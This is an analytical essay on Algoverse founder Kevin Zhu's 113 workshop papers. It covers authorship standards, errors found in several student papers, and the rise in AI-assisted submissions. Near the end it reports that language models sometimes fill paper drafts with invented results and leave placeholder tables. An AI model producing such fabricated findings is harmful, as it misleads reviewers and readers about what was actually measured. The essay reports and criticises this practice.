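Zhu is right that he did not cause the field's shortage of reviewers, but his critic is also right that one company supplied a noticeable part of a workshop. The critic's figure matters more for the future, because others could copy the business. If 20 programmes (ProPublica counted at least that many in 2023) each got ten papers into a workshop of this size, they would fill 200 of its 223 places, though each programme's share would be under 5%.

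### What NeurIPS changed for 2026

NeurIPS expanded from 63 workshops in 2025 to 102 in 2026, but it still accepted only 21% to 26% of workshop proposals at each of its three sites. Getting a workshop approved is now about as hard as getting a paper into the main track, which may be another reason outsiders overestimate workshop papers.

To protect the quality of workshops, NeurIPS also limited each workshop to eight organisers and each organiser to two proposals. It reported five cases in which organisers broke these rules. Zamzmi and colleagues warned that they might reject proposals containing material made up by a language model, and barred reviewers from using language models. They also tightened the rules on conflicts of interest. In 2025 organisers had to stay out of decisions on papers from their own institution. Now organisers and anyone with a close personal or professional tie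 to them, such as their doctoral students, may not submit papers to the workshop at all.

This last rule restricts who may submit to a particular workshop, but the guidance does not limit how many papers one author may submit across all workshops. Individual workshops may set their own limits. Zamzmi and colleagues kept the recommendation of three reviews per paper, so an author with 89 workshop papers would still need about 267 reviews from volunteers. Such an author also has more places to submit, since the number of workshops rose from 63 to 102.

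## Whether one person can be an author of 113 papers

A working year of 2,000 hours divided among 113 papers is just under 18 hours per paper, if the author does nothing else. Zhu also ran a company with several cohorts of students a year, so he probably had much less. If the business took half his time, he would have had about nine hours per paper.

In 18 hours, Zhu could meet a team for half an hour every week of a 12-week course, read the draft carefully twice and look through the main results. With nine hours, he would have to give up most of the meetings. Either way, he wouldn't have time to write the code, run the experiments or learn an unfamiliar subject such as the assessment of skin lesions. An Algoverse team probably spends between 180 and 480 hours on a paper, so even 18 hours from Zhu would equal 4% to 10% of the students' time.

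The yearly average also doesn't account for deadlines, which for NeurIPS workshops fell around late August and early September. Spending two hours on the final draft of each of 89 papers would take 178 hours, more than four full working weeks, when most of the teams were finishing at once. If Zhu had started sooner, he would have been reading earlier drafts. He would have saved a little time if some of the 89 were the same paper at two workshops.

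This makes it nearly impossible to contribute much to every paper, but a small contribution to each is feasible. A supervisor who has followed a project can read its draft much faster than a stranger, so Farid's remark that he could not carefully read 100 technical papers a year is not quite a fair comparison.

### Zhu's part in the papers

Zhu told The Guardian that he had supervised the papers, which he called team efforts. He said that, at a minimum, he helped review the methods and experimental design in proposals and commented on full drafts before submission. He also said that projects in areas such as linguistics and healthcare had mentors or principal investigators with relevant expertise.

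If he spent two hours on each proposal and three on each draft, this minimum would come to 565 hours for 113 papers, or about 14 weeks of full-time work. A busy director could manage that, although the weeks before the NeurIPS deadlines would have been very hard.

Some former students support his account. On Algoverse's course page, one who worked on skin-tone bias thanks a mentor and "the program director, Kevin" for making the research "taxing but never burdensome". A student on a different team thanked "Kevin and Sean". But the company chose these testimonials for its advertising, and they cover only a few of its teams.

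Algoverse gives Zhu the title of program director and calls seven of his colleagues principal investigators. In his company biography, he describes his work as "providing guidance and opportunities" and does not mention leading research projects. Small companies can use titles loosely, so this is only weak evidence that others usually directed the research.

No public account describes what Zhu did on each paper, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the research questions came from him, how often his comments changed an experiment, or whether he looked at any of the code and data.

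### What authorship requires

The criteria that researchers cite most often are in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. ICMJE, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, wrote them for medical journals, so they do not bind AI conferences. An author must meet all four conditions:

1. make a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
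2. draft the paper, or review it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that someone properly investigates any question about its accuracy or integrity.

A programme director might teach the students, suggest topics and edit drafts. Teaching does not meet the first condition, because a lecture to every team is not a contribution to any one study. Suggesting a topic might meet it if the topic is specific enough, such as testing whether a particular change in training reduces flattery in chatbots, rather than just looking at flattery. Reviewing a design, as Zhu says he did, should count if the review changed the design in some important way, but approving a plan that was already sound probably should not.

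The second condition depends more on the content of the director's edits than on their number. ICMJE says that language editing and proofreading alone are not enough for authorship. A single comment that the main comparison is unfair could count for more than corrections on every page. The third condition is the easiest to meet because approving a paper takes a minute, though approval means little from someone who has not read it.

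The fourth condition is the hardest to meet 113 times. ICMJE expects an author to know which co-authors are responsible for which other parts of the work and to have confidence in the integrity of their contributions, but not to have checked everything personally. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* gives a definition under which authors must see that questions are resolved even about parts "in which the author was not personally involved". Reddit users have alleged errors in some of Zhu's papers, and he should therefore make sure that someone investigates them, whoever wrote the passages in question. One person could do that for a few papers at a time, but it would be much harder if the same mistake turned up in dozens.

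ICMJE also says that neither obtaining funding nor "general supervision of a research group" is enough by itself to make someone an author. Running Algoverse therefore does not entitle Zhu to authorship of its papers; he needs to have contributed to each one.

The Association for Computing Machinery's *Policy on Authorship* (ACM, 2023) sets similar criteria for ACM publications. It requires substantial intellectual contributions to only "some components" of the work, so a supervisor who helped mainly with the design could meet this requirement. But it also requires every author to take full responsibility for all the content. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML are not ACM conferences, so the policy is relevant here mainly as a statement of what computer scientists consider proper.

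ACM's rules are also the clearest on gift authorship, the practice of listing someone who did not contribute enough. ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines it as co-authorship given as a reward, payment or incentive, and gives the example of someone who becomes a co-author in exchange for reviewing a paper before submission. Half of the minimum contribution Zhu describes is uncomfortably close to this example, but the other half, reviewing the design, could take him beyond it. The example also involves an exchange, and there is no public evidence that any team offered Zhu authorship in return for comments.

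Algoverse does not fit ACM's definition of purchased authorship well, though some of Zhu's critics call it "pay-to-play". ACM defines purchased authorship as paying to be on a paper without contributing anything to it. Algoverse's students pay for the course and, by most accounts, do most of the research.

The AI conferences have shorter rules. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says that authors should be "exactly those individuals who made a significant contribution to the research", and that the submitting author must make sure all the others have approved the final version. NeurIPS, in its 2026 reviewing guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets, holds authors fully responsible for text, figures and references, including anything AI helped to produce. It can investigate a paper even after publication and revoke its published status. ICLR makes authors' names public at the end of review,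 and its organisers argue that people who ask others to review a paper should be willing to be publicly associated with it. Zhu meets that last expectation, since he advertises his total.

ICLR has also required authors to disclose any use of language models since its 2026 conference. To follow such a rule, an author has to know how his co-authors used them. Zhu told The Guardian that his teams "sometimes" used language models for copy-editing. That general answer is understandable in an interview, but a conference would need to know about each paper.

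These rules apply to the main conferences, and workshops may set their own. In practice the difference is small, because few organisers check who did the work. ICMJE says that authors, not editors, are responsible for deciding who qualifies. Workshop organisers who accepted one of Zhu's papers were not confirming that he was an author of it.

### Where his name appears

The ACL Anthology's page for Kevin Zhu has 22 entries, 18 of them from 2025. Most are workshop papers, but *NovelHopQA* is in the main proceedings of EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The paper presents a test of how well models answer questions about long novels.

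Zhu is never the first author. He is last on ten entries, second to last on seven, and third or fourth from the end on the other five. The papers generally list the students first and a small group of senior people last. Sean O'Brien is on 13, and Vasu Sharma, a research scientist at Meta and one of Algoverse's principal investigators, is on nine. On all but four entries, Zhu has at least one co-author who is listed on the company's team page.

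University laboratories usually arrange names this way. Marymount University tells its researchers that the last author is often the principal investigator, who may have had the main idea and provided mentorship, resources or funding. In Levenstein Lab's *Authorship Guidelines*, the last place "signals supervisory and intellectual oversight of the project". By that convention, Zhu's position on ten entries implies that he oversaw the research, yet on seven of them one of the company's principal investigators comes before him. Zhu may have led those projects, or Algoverse may put its founder last regardless. Author order is poor evidence for either explanation. Bernstein, a computer scientist who normally lists his co-authors alphabetically, calls reordering names a "noisy, superficial, error-prone" way to communicate who did what.

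*CoVeGAT*, a method for checking whether a quotation supports a claim, appears in the proceedings of two 2025 workshops with the same title and abstract but different author lists. Both lists start with the same five people, followed by Sharma, O'Brien and Zhu in one and only Zhu in the other. Under ICMJE's rules, a paper should list everyone who meets the conditions for authorship and nobody else, so one of the lists is wrong unless Sharma and O'Brien contributed to only one version. Somebody may just have forgotten to enter two names, but a wrong list would still mean that two senior researchers either lost credit they had earned or received credit they had not.

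Algoverse's announcement of its NeurIPS papers credits only students, so it does not help establish who supervised what. *ERGO*, a method for keeping models on track in long conversations, has three authors in the announcement but seven in the Anthology's version, including Zhu, Sharma and O'Brien.

### If listing Zhu is optional

The claim that students may leave Zhu off their papers comes from a single LessWrong commenter. Algoverse does not state an authorship rule on its home, course or team pages, though the rule may be in material for enrolled students.

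If the rule exists, few teams seem to have used it. His 89 papers at NeurIPS are probably close to the company's total, so nearly every team must have included him.

Optional authorship makes little sense under any of the criteria. If Zhu met ICMJE's four conditions on a paper, the students had to list him, and if he did not, they could only thank him in the acknowledgements. The word "exactly" in ICML's rule also rules out a choice. ACM requires authors to list everyone who qualifies, and if he was listed on papers where he did not qualify as a reward for his help, it would consider that gift authorship. ACM calls adding a well-known name to improve a paper's chances guest authorship, but that would do little where reviewers see an anonymous copy. Under the NeurIPS rule, every listed author is responsible for the content, whether or not the students had a choice about listing Zhu.

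"Optional" could have a more innocent meaning, that each team should decide whether Zhu helped enough. ICMJE gives that decision to the people who carried out the work. But here those people are mostly students, some still at school, who may want a recommendation from the company Zhu founded. A sixteen-year-old is unlikely to tell him that his comments were not substantial enough.

Students at a university could at least take an authorship dispute to someone else. The ICMJE says that when authors cannot agree, the institution where they did the work should investigate. Brown University makes principal investigators responsible for an ethical and transparent approach to authorship and offers them resources for this. At Algoverse, the institution that would investigate is the company Zhu founded.

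### Other authors with very long lists

Long publication lists are not new. In 2018 John Ioannidis, Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack published a study in Nature of "hyperprolific" authors, people with more than 72 full papers in a calendar year, or one every five days. They found more than 9,000 in Scopus, a large database of journals and conference proceedings, for the years 2000 to 2016. Most were physicists in collaborations so big that a single paper can have over a thousand authors. The researchers excluded these physicists. They also excluded authors with Chinese or Korean names, because Scopus often confuses people who share a name, which left 265 authors.

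They wrote to all 265 and asked how they did it. The 81 who replied mentioned hard work, leading several teams, mentoring many young researchers and sleeping only a few hours a night. Twenty-seven also answered questions about ICMJE's conditions, and 19 of them admitted that they had failed to meet at least one condition more than a quarter of the time. This group is small and chose to answer, so the proportion may not hold for everyone with a long list of papers. But the answers do show that established scientists sometimes put their names on papers without meeting the standard.

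Ioannidis and two other colleagues studied the subject again in 2024, using a lower threshold of more than 60 papers a year. They found over 1,200 authors outside physics who met it in 2022, about three times as many as in 2016, and worried that authorship standards were loosening.

Zhu's 113 papers are far above both thresholds, but he would probably not have appeared in either study. The researchers counted formally published papers, which would leave out his work at NeurIPS workshops. Such a search will miss anyone in AI who presents mainly at workshops, so there may be others like him.

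The comparison most favorable to Zhu is with the head of a large laboratory, who may supervise dozens of researchers through experienced staff. Algoverse similarly has mentors and principal investigators between Zhu and the students. Workshop papers are also shorter than most journal articles and need less of a supervisor's time.

But a laboratory's papers usually have more in common than Zhu's do. Several of the hyperprolific authors in the 2018 study worked at Erasmus University Rotterdam on the Rotterdam Study, which has followed the health of local residents since 1990. Someone who knows that data well can contribute to many papers based on it without starting again each time. Zhu's Anthology entries from 2025 alone include work on phishing websites, genetic variants, the Comanche language and sarcasm. Nearly all of them involve language models, so he could use his knowledge of how to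 test a model in each, but he would need other expertise to check whether a genetic variant had the right label. Doctoral students also spend years learning to catch their own mistakes, while many of Zhu's co-authors were doing research for the first time and needed closer checking.

### Custom and responsibility

Much of Zhu's defence rests on the custom of supervisors being co-authors of their students' papers, which few people object to. In *Authorship*, a guide for students, one academic expects to be involved in enough of their students' projects to be a co-author "by the nature of the supervisory relationship". The Levenstein Lab argues for adding a name in doubtful cases, because it takes almost nothing from the existing authors and can help someone early in their career. *ERGO* still has students as its first authors and Zhu's name at the end.

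That argument is strongest for a junior researcher who needs the credit. Zhu's case is different because he advertises his total, which helps to sell a course. Giving him generous credit may not hurt his co-authors, but it can mislead his customers, because a parent who sees the total may reasonably think he did a good deal of work on each paper.

Whatever the custom, an author also cannot answer for work he had no time to examine. Zhu would need to know each study well enough to notice when a result looked wrong, and to know whom to ask about it. He would not need to have run the experiments himself, and on a paper with an expert supervisor he could reasonably rely on that person for the specialised parts. He could probably know a few dozen similar papers that well, but it is hard to believe he could know all 113.

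Farid's claim that Zhu could not have contributed meaningfully is therefore too strong if it is meant to cover every paper. If Zhu has accurately described the least he does on a paper, he can fairly claim authorship wherever his comments improved the design or the argument. Where he only approved a good proposal and tidied the draft, an acknowledgement would have been more accurate. There are probably papers of both kinds, and Algoverse could sort them. Teams that write in shared documents usually have a record of who suggested what, and the company could use it to publish a short statement of each author's contribution, as some journals already do.

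## What is in the papers

No systematic audit of Zhu's 113 papers is publicly known. Critics have picked out papers they believe contain mistakes, and Algoverse advertises the ones that did best, so neither selection shows how good the rest are. A few papers can still show what sort of research the programme produces and what kinds of mistakes get through.

A full audit would take a lot of work. For *PaperBench*, a test of how well AI systems replicate AI research, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) also asked people with machine-learning PhDs to replicate three papers from ICML. After 48 hours, the participants' best attempts scored only 41.4%. At 48 hours each, 113 papers would take 5,424 hours, or almost three years of full-time work. The real figure is probably lower, because most student papers involve simpler experiments than those at ICML.

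Automated checking would take less work. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker based on the language model GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers. Someone could run it on Zhu's papers and on other papers from the same workshops. The comparison would be needed to tell whether Zhu's papers have more mistakes than the average workshop paper.

Orabona, Koyejo, Donoho and colleagues (2025) argue that machine-learning conferences have accepted, and sometimes highlighted, flawed studies and have no robust process for correcting them. They want conferences to open a track for refutations and critiques. Without one, people who find a mistake in a workshop paper can do little more than write to the authors or post on a forum, which is how the complaints about Zhu's papers ended up on Reddit.

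### Small tests of existing models

Most of the papers on the ACL Anthology's page for Kevin Zhu have a similar design. The authors assemble a small dataset or devise a new way of instructing a language model, then see how well a few existing models do.

The subjects often sound more specialised than the experiments are. For a paper on Comanche, an endangered language, researchers collected 412 phrases and tested whether two models could identify the language. The models did poorly until they were given five examples, and then were almost perfect. Identifying a language is much easier than translating it, and the researchers present their work as a first step.

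*VariantBench*, which tests how models classify genetic variants, has a similar limit. It gives the models 100 variants, with the evidence for each already arranged to fit five standard criteria. The models have to apply published rules to that evidence, which takes less expertise than gathering and judging it in a clinic. This partly answers the researchers General cited, who doubted that anyone could work seriously across so many fields so quickly. But someone who knows the field would still have to check that the simplified task resembles the real one.

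Some papers are more technical. *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer* (2025) tests whether applying a single matrix to a general model's internal representations can reproduce much of the effect of fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts the model to a particular task. On ten datasets of text and images, the matrix did better than a standard simple method and sometimes came close to real fine-tuning.

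That preprint has two lead authors from Algoverse and a senior author from Brown University, and does not list Zhu. Reddit critics alleged that he puts his name on every Algoverse paper. The preprint is a counterexample, and it supports the claim that teams are allowed to leave him off, even if few do.

### The papers criticised on Reddit

The Reddit critics singled out four papers. They alleged that one had identical numbers in its tables for two opposite conditions, and that another used a dataset with 711 faulty prompts, although its authors had said that humans reviewed the dataset. They also complained of results that did not match an abstract, methods credited to the wrong researchers, and incorrect citations. Most of these charges are unconfirmed, but they can be partly checked against the abstracts of two papers that fit the critics' descriptions.

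*GASLIGHTBENCH* tests whether language models abandon correct answers under social pressure, such as flattery or a false citation. It has 24,160 single prompts and 720 longer conversations. The complaint about 711 prompts probably concerns this paper. If the critics counted correctly, about 3% of the single prompts are faulty.

That is a small share, but it could still matter. According to the abstract, the models answered 92% to 98% of the single prompts correctly. A model at 98% got only 2% of them wrong, which is fewer than the alleged number of faulty prompts. The faults could account for much of the difference between models, or for none of it if they did not affect the scoring. They would distort the results more if they were concentrated in one of the ten types of pressure. If the types have equal numbers of prompts, 711 would be 29% of one type. Removing the faulty prompts and recalculating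 the scores would settle this.

Faulty prompts would not prove that the human review never happened. Reading all 24,160 prompts at ten seconds each would take 67 hours, which a team could manage, though tired readers would miss some faults. The authors may also have reviewed only a sample, in which case they should have said so.

If the complaint about a misleading abstract also refers to *GASLIGHTBENCH*, the version on NeurIPS's website does not support it. That version reports that models did well on single prompts and that scores varied far more in conversations, from about 60% to 98%. The critics may have read an earlier version.

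Another likely target is *User Confidence-Fueled Stereotypes*. It adapts the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure unconscious bias in people, and has the user express confidence in a particular association. The paper reports that when a model had a clear bias, the user's confidence reversed it.

If this is the paper that reports identical numbers for opposite conditions, the mistake would affect its main comparison. Someone may have pasted the same results into a table twice, or the code may have ignored the setting that was supposed to change, so the team unknowingly ran the same experiment twice. The numbers could also have been invented, but no public evidence points to invention rather than a mistake. The experiment's original outputs would show which happened.

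The abstract contains obvious errors, including "the the" and "it's bias", though they do not affect the results. Zhu told The Guardian that he comments on full drafts before submission, so either he did not read this one closely or the authors did not act on his comments. The errors also suggest that students wrote the abstract themselves, since language models rarely make such mistakes.

Wrong citations can come from careless copying as well as from a language model, and they also appear in papers from outside Algoverse. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues at GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported more than 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025.

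### EnDive

*EnDive*, one of the programme's best papers, appeared in EMNLP's Findings, a collection of papers that pass the conference's review but don't get a place in the main proceedings. That review is considerably harder to pass than a typical workshop's.

*EnDive* (2025) tested whether language models do worse when a question is in a dialect of English. It took 12 existing tests of reading, programming, mathematics and logic, and used the model GPT-4o to rewrite the questions in African American, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. It left out translations that were too close to the original. An earlier version of the paper tested five models, and the published version tested seven.

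They took some care over the translations. Native speakers rated a sample of 120, and the average scores for faithfulness, fluency and formality were all at least 6.02 out of 7. The authors also had GPT-4o compare the translations with those of an older, rule-based system. This is a weak test because GPT-4o had written the new translations itself, but models from two other companies also strongly preferred them.

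The authors conclude that models "consistently underperform" on dialects, which is a little too strong. In the preprint's main table, DeepSeek-v3 did worse on the dialect in 94 of its 120 comparisons and better in 26. Some of the drops were large. When the model reasoned step by step, Jamaican English lowered its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 90% to 81%.

Translation errors may explain part of the largest drops. On a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, DeepSeek-v3 fell from 88% in standard English to 53% in Jamaican English, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The model may find these sentences hard, but a translator can also easily spoil such a puzzle by changing a pronoun or making the sentence ambiguous. A sample of 120 translations would include only about ten from each test, so it could miss such errors. The authors would need to have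 native speakers solve the translated puzzles to know how much of the drop is due to the model.

In the programming comparison, the authors removed translations that were too similar to the original, which left only 25 of 164 problems in Indian English. DeepSeek-v3 scored 96% on them, or 24 out of 25. Its score in standard English was 94.05%, which is impossible in a single run on 25 problems, so the authors apparently used a different set of problems for standard English or averaged several runs. If the sets were different, the comparison mixes the effect of dialect with the difficulty of the problems.

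The preprint's appendix has clearer mistakes. Two tables report different measures of the translations' variety, yet all eight values for one logic test match to four decimal places. In five other places, the tables contain the same pair of values in opposite order, each time giving *EnDive* the higher score in the second table. Somebody probably mixed up values when assembling the tables, but only the original outputs could show how. The authors also write that their translations "generally outperformed" the rule-based ones on the first measure, although the rule-based system has the higher value in 30 of 46 comparisons.

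None of this overturns the main result, because the measures of variety are separate from how well models answered the questions. *EnDive* addresses a worthwhile question, and its authors did more to validate their data than many beginners would. However, a senior author could have found the appendix's mistakes in an hour by comparing the tables.

### MiSCHiEF

*MiSCHiEF*, the image-and-caption test, went from a NeurIPS workshop to EACL, where it appeared among the short papers. One pair of captions describes a woman plugging a lamp into an outlet and a woman plugging in a fork. Another contrasts a person in Kente cloth, from West Africa, with a person in a poncho.

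*MiSCHiEF* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the captions for its test and an OpenAI model to create and edit the images. The researchers checked the results by hand and discarded images they could not fix, which left 190 pairs about safety and 279 about culture. They acknowledge that the dataset is small and that they could not afford a full evaluation by people from varied cultural backgrounds. The lack of that evaluation is a significant gap because the test concerns whether images represent those cultures correctly.

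One of their main findings is that models are better at confirming a correct caption than at rejecting a wrong one. The preprint's results support this for most of the models. Accuracy was higher for correct captions in 14 of 20 comparisons, and one model accepted every caption in the culture set. But GPT-4o, the strongest model overall, was better at rejecting wrong captions in all four of its comparisons, and the authors note that it was more balanced than the others.

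Another finding does not match the data. The authors write that models "consistently" do better at choosing between two captions for an image than between two images for a caption. The table shows the preprint's accuracy figures for each model on both tasks, in percent.

| Model | Culture, choosing an image | Culture, choosing a caption | Safety, choosing an image | Safety, choosing a caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
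| Qwen 3B | 62.72 | 87.46 | 54.50 | 47.62 |
| InternVL | 70.61 | 37.99 | 58.95 | 87.37 |
| Phi 3.5 | 82.80 | 79.93 | 50.53 | 81.58 |
| Llava-Next-Video | 47.67 | 28.74 | 45.26 | 79.47 |
| GPT-4o | 93.24 | 86.24 | 93.15 | 85.78 |

Choosing a caption was easier in only four of the ten comparisons. The average over all ten was about four points higher for captions, but the safety set accounts for all of that difference. In the culture set, the models did better on average when choosing an image. A more accurate conclusion would have been that the difference depends on the model and the subject.

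The authors may have added GPT-4o late without revising the whole text. The abstract mentions four models, but the table has five. The abstract also gives 51.05% as the highest score for matching two captions to two images in the safety set, but GPT-4o scored 57.89%. Both discrepancies remain in the ACL Anthology's version of the abstract. Most of GPT-4o's percentages in the culture set don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 279, while nearly all the other models' scores do. The authors may have tested GPT-4o on a slightly different version of the data, or some of its answers may have been unusable.

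In the matching task, two captions and two images can be paired in only two ways, so a model that guesses should be right half the time. The authors put chance at 25%, which is correct only if the model may give both captions the same image. All ten scores are between 41% and 58%, so the models may have done little better than guessing. This would strengthen the authors' claim that the task is hard for them. But GPT-4o chose the right image for a single caption 93% of the time, and could have solved most of the matching problems by doing the same for each caption in turn. Its low score may be due to how the authors worded the task or read the answers.

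The idea behind *MiSCHiEF* is good, and the dataset could be useful to others. But the paper's conclusions are broader than its table supports, and reviewers at a respected conference still accepted it.

Algoverse also lists *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* as an oral presentation at a NeurIPS workshop, which suggests that the organisers thought it was one of the workshop's better papers.

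### One paper in two proceedings

*CoVeGAT* presents a method for checking quotations. The method breaks each sentence into subject, verb and object, has a language model assess the match, and passes the result to a neural network that makes the final decision. To test it, the authors collected 500 genuine pairs of claims and quotations and made 500 false ones with small changes.

The abstract reports that seven language models got at most 82.5% of the pairs right, while a much simpler classifier got 96.4%. It gives no accuracy for *CoVeGAT* itself, and fairly presents the result as evidence for simple methods. The comparison is not quite even, though, because a classifier of this kind has to learn from labelled examples and the language models were given none. The classifier may have learned to recognise traces of how the authors altered the quotations, which would not help it with real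 misquotations.

Two workshops published *CoVeGAT*, one on comparing rule-based systems with language models and the other on ethical concerns about language models. The author lists differ, which raises a question about credit, separate from the problem of the double listing.

Proceedings like these are normally archival, so the organisers would expect work not published elsewhere. Whether the authors broke a rule depends on the two workshops' policies and on what the authors told the organisers. The papers could differ in ways the abstract does not show. If they are essentially the same, the authors should ask one workshop to withdraw its copy or add a note pointing to the other. Someone may have submitted to both workshops in case one rejected the paper, then forgotten to withdraw one submission.

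Presenting a paper at two non-archival workshops is different. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* appeared at two NeurIPS workshops, one on AI for health and one on AI agents. In its simulated conversations between patients and AI doctors, a correct human intervention raised the accuracy of diagnoses by up to 40%, while a wrong or biased one lowered it by up to 6%. Specialists in both fields could have useful comments on these results.

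Both practices make a paper count less informative. *CoVeGAT* accounts for two of Zhu's 22 entries in the Anthology, though it is probably one piece of research.

### The PaperBench claim

In April 2025 Algoverse announced that OpenAI had featured a student paper, *Semantic Self-Consistency*, "among 20 state-of-the-art AI research papers" in PaperBench. The paper, which appeared at a NeurIPS workshop on mathematical reasoning, builds on a common technique in which a model answers a question several times and the most frequent answer is chosen. Its method also compares the reasoning behind the answers.

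*Semantic Self-Consistency* is not among the 20 papers, contrary to the claim. Starace and colleagues chose all 20 from the spotlights and orals at ICML 2024. They also released two papers from NeurIPS 2024 workshops as a development set, which is used to build and adjust a test before the real evaluation. The student paper is very probably one of those two, which would fit Algoverse's statement that OpenAI had contacted one of the students to collaborate.

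Being in the development set is still unusual recognition for a student project. OpenAI's researchers must have thought the paper described an experiment clearly enough for someone else to attempt it. But a reader of Algoverse's announcement would assume they had judged it one of the 20 best examples of current research, which they had not. Algoverse may have misunderstood the difference when OpenAI wrote to one of its students, and it could correct the post by changing one sentence.

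### What a citation shows

Algoverse also advertises citations. In December 2024 it wrote that researchers at institutions including Microsoft, Oxford and the US National Institutes of Health had cited four of its student papers, and that this demonstrated the students' impact on the future of AI.

A citation, which many student papers do not receive, shows that another researcher knew of a paper and thought it relevant, but not that the researcher checked its results. Researchers cite papers in long lists of related work, often after reading only the abstract, and sometimes to point out a weakness. *EnDive* cites *AAVENUE*, one of the four papers Algoverse advertised, for its human-validated tests of African American English, but adds that it covers only one dialect. The two papers share several authors, including Zhu, so this citation is not independent.

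The institution's name adds little, because a citation by a Microsoft researcher is not an endorsement by the company. A better sign of quality would be another team using the dataset and getting similar results, or building on the method and finding that it works. A few citations of that kind would be stronger evidence than dozens in lists of related work.

### Was it vibe coding?

Farid's suspicion that "the whole thing, top to bottom" is vibe coding is hard to test from the papers, because both language models and students can write correct or faulty programs. Using AI to write code is acceptable if someone understood the program and checked that it ran the experiment described in the paper.

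The best evidence would come from the teams' code and its history of changes. A large program that appears all at once and is never revised would suggest that nobody worked through it, though some programmers upload only their finished work. An independent researcher could also run the code, compare its output with the published tables and ask the teams to explain how the code works. If many teams could not, Farid would have a strong case.

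The claim that the work is vibe coding "top to bottom" is much stronger than the public evidence for it. Former students describe debugging and coding late at night, which suggests real involvement, but Algoverse chose those testimonials. *EnDive* and *MiSCHiEF* disclose that language models produced much of their data, which is now a normal research method and is not vibe coding. The two papers also relied on native speakers and on checking images by hand, so "top to bottom" is an exaggeration for them at least.

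Most of the mistakes in the two preprints are in the writing. One team's claim that choosing captions is consistently easier contradicts its own table, but the code may be good and the final draft careless. The repeated values in *EnDive* could come from a faulty program or from copying by hand. The allegation of identical numbers for opposite conditions, if confirmed, would be better evidence for Farid, though only about one paper, because ignoring a setting is a typical fault in code that nobody has read closely.

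Algoverse could do a lot to answer the charge by publishing the code and raw outputs for all its papers. Critics could then check the tables without having to guess whether a person or an AI wrote the programs.

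## How AI tools raised the number of papers

AI conferences were growing quickly before language models could do much of the work behind a paper, but they have grown far faster since 2025. The table shows submissions, not accepted papers.

| Venue | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main track | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 2.3 times in five years |
| ICLR | about 12,000 (2025) | about 20,000 (2026) | 1.7 times in one year |
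| ICLR | about 20,000 (2026) | about 60,000 (2027) | 3 times in one year |
| TMLR | 500 in about 60 days | 500 in 19 days | about 3 times in one year |

NeurIPS published its own counts. The ICLR figures are rounded and come from the organisers of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, who cited them to explain changes to their own rules. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) takes submissions all year. Its single-author submissions grew 13-fold in the year that its total submissions tripled, according to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心.

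The figure of 55,972 submissions that some people quote for ICLR 2026 is almost certainly the running total since 2013. It comes from a table by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, which Hiemstra (2026) shared on the social network Mastodon. Zhou wrote in the headline that ICLR 2027 received more submissions than all previous years combined. If 55,972 papers had arrived for 2026 alone, adding the 12,000 from 2025 would take the total past 60,000, and the headline would be false.

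Submissions have also surged in theoretical computer science. STOC reports that two other theory conferences received more papers for 2027 than for 2026, with increases of 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS. STOC itself had about 800 submissions in each of the past two years, and its organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for the next. Theory has not attracted as many newcomers as machine learning, so popularity is less likely to explain such a sudden rise.

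Zhu's 113 papers date from before the steepest part of this growth, and his students had weaker tools than students have now.

### What AI does at each step

A typical machine-learning paper needs an idea, code, experiments, text and references. Kusumegi, writing in *Science* in December 2025, judged that language models had probably made the most difference so far in writing the text. In *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), the editors of the journal TMLR write that AI can now do much of the methodological work on its own.

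An AI model can list research questions in seconds, but the organisers of ICLR write that current systems "seem to have poor taste in research questions", even when the resulting papers are correct.

Coding and running experiments have changed more. In 2025 a student could ask a model to write code for a small test, but often had to run it, spot errors and ask for corrections. An agent, a program that lets a model run code and act on the results, can now do all of this. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, three coding agents that any student can use. They gave the agents starting topics from 13 areas of computer science and only light guidance. The agents chose the idea, ran the experiments, wrote the paper and revised it. Zhang and colleagues caution that "feasibility is not the same as quality".

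Some authors seem to submit papers before finishing the experiments. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with signs of this. Several have table captions with instructions to replace the numbers with real measurements before submission. One abstract has a gap where the main findings should be. Shah also found more than a dozen preprints with similar signs. One reports a 100% success rate in its abstract, but the table with the supporting results appears under the words "Planning scenario, not measured results".

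Shah notes that this does not show whether the authors used AI or meant to mislead anyone. AI is a likely explanation, because language models often fill a draft with invented numbers and add a note to replace them. Twenty papers are just 0.03% of the submissions to ICLR 2027, but his search could find only papers that still contained the evidence.

Language models now write fluent prose almost for free, which helps researchers who are not native English speakers. But a fluent paper may still not explain its work clearly. Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, thinks that many, perhaps most, papers written by language models have paragraphs that do not add up to a good scientific narrative.

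References are quick to generate and easy to get wrong. 机器之心 cites a Columbia University study of biomedical papers in the PubMed Central database, which found that about 4 papers in 10,000 had at least one made-up reference in 2023, and about 57 in 10,000 did by early 2026. The share is still small, but authors could have prevented these errors by looking up each reference.

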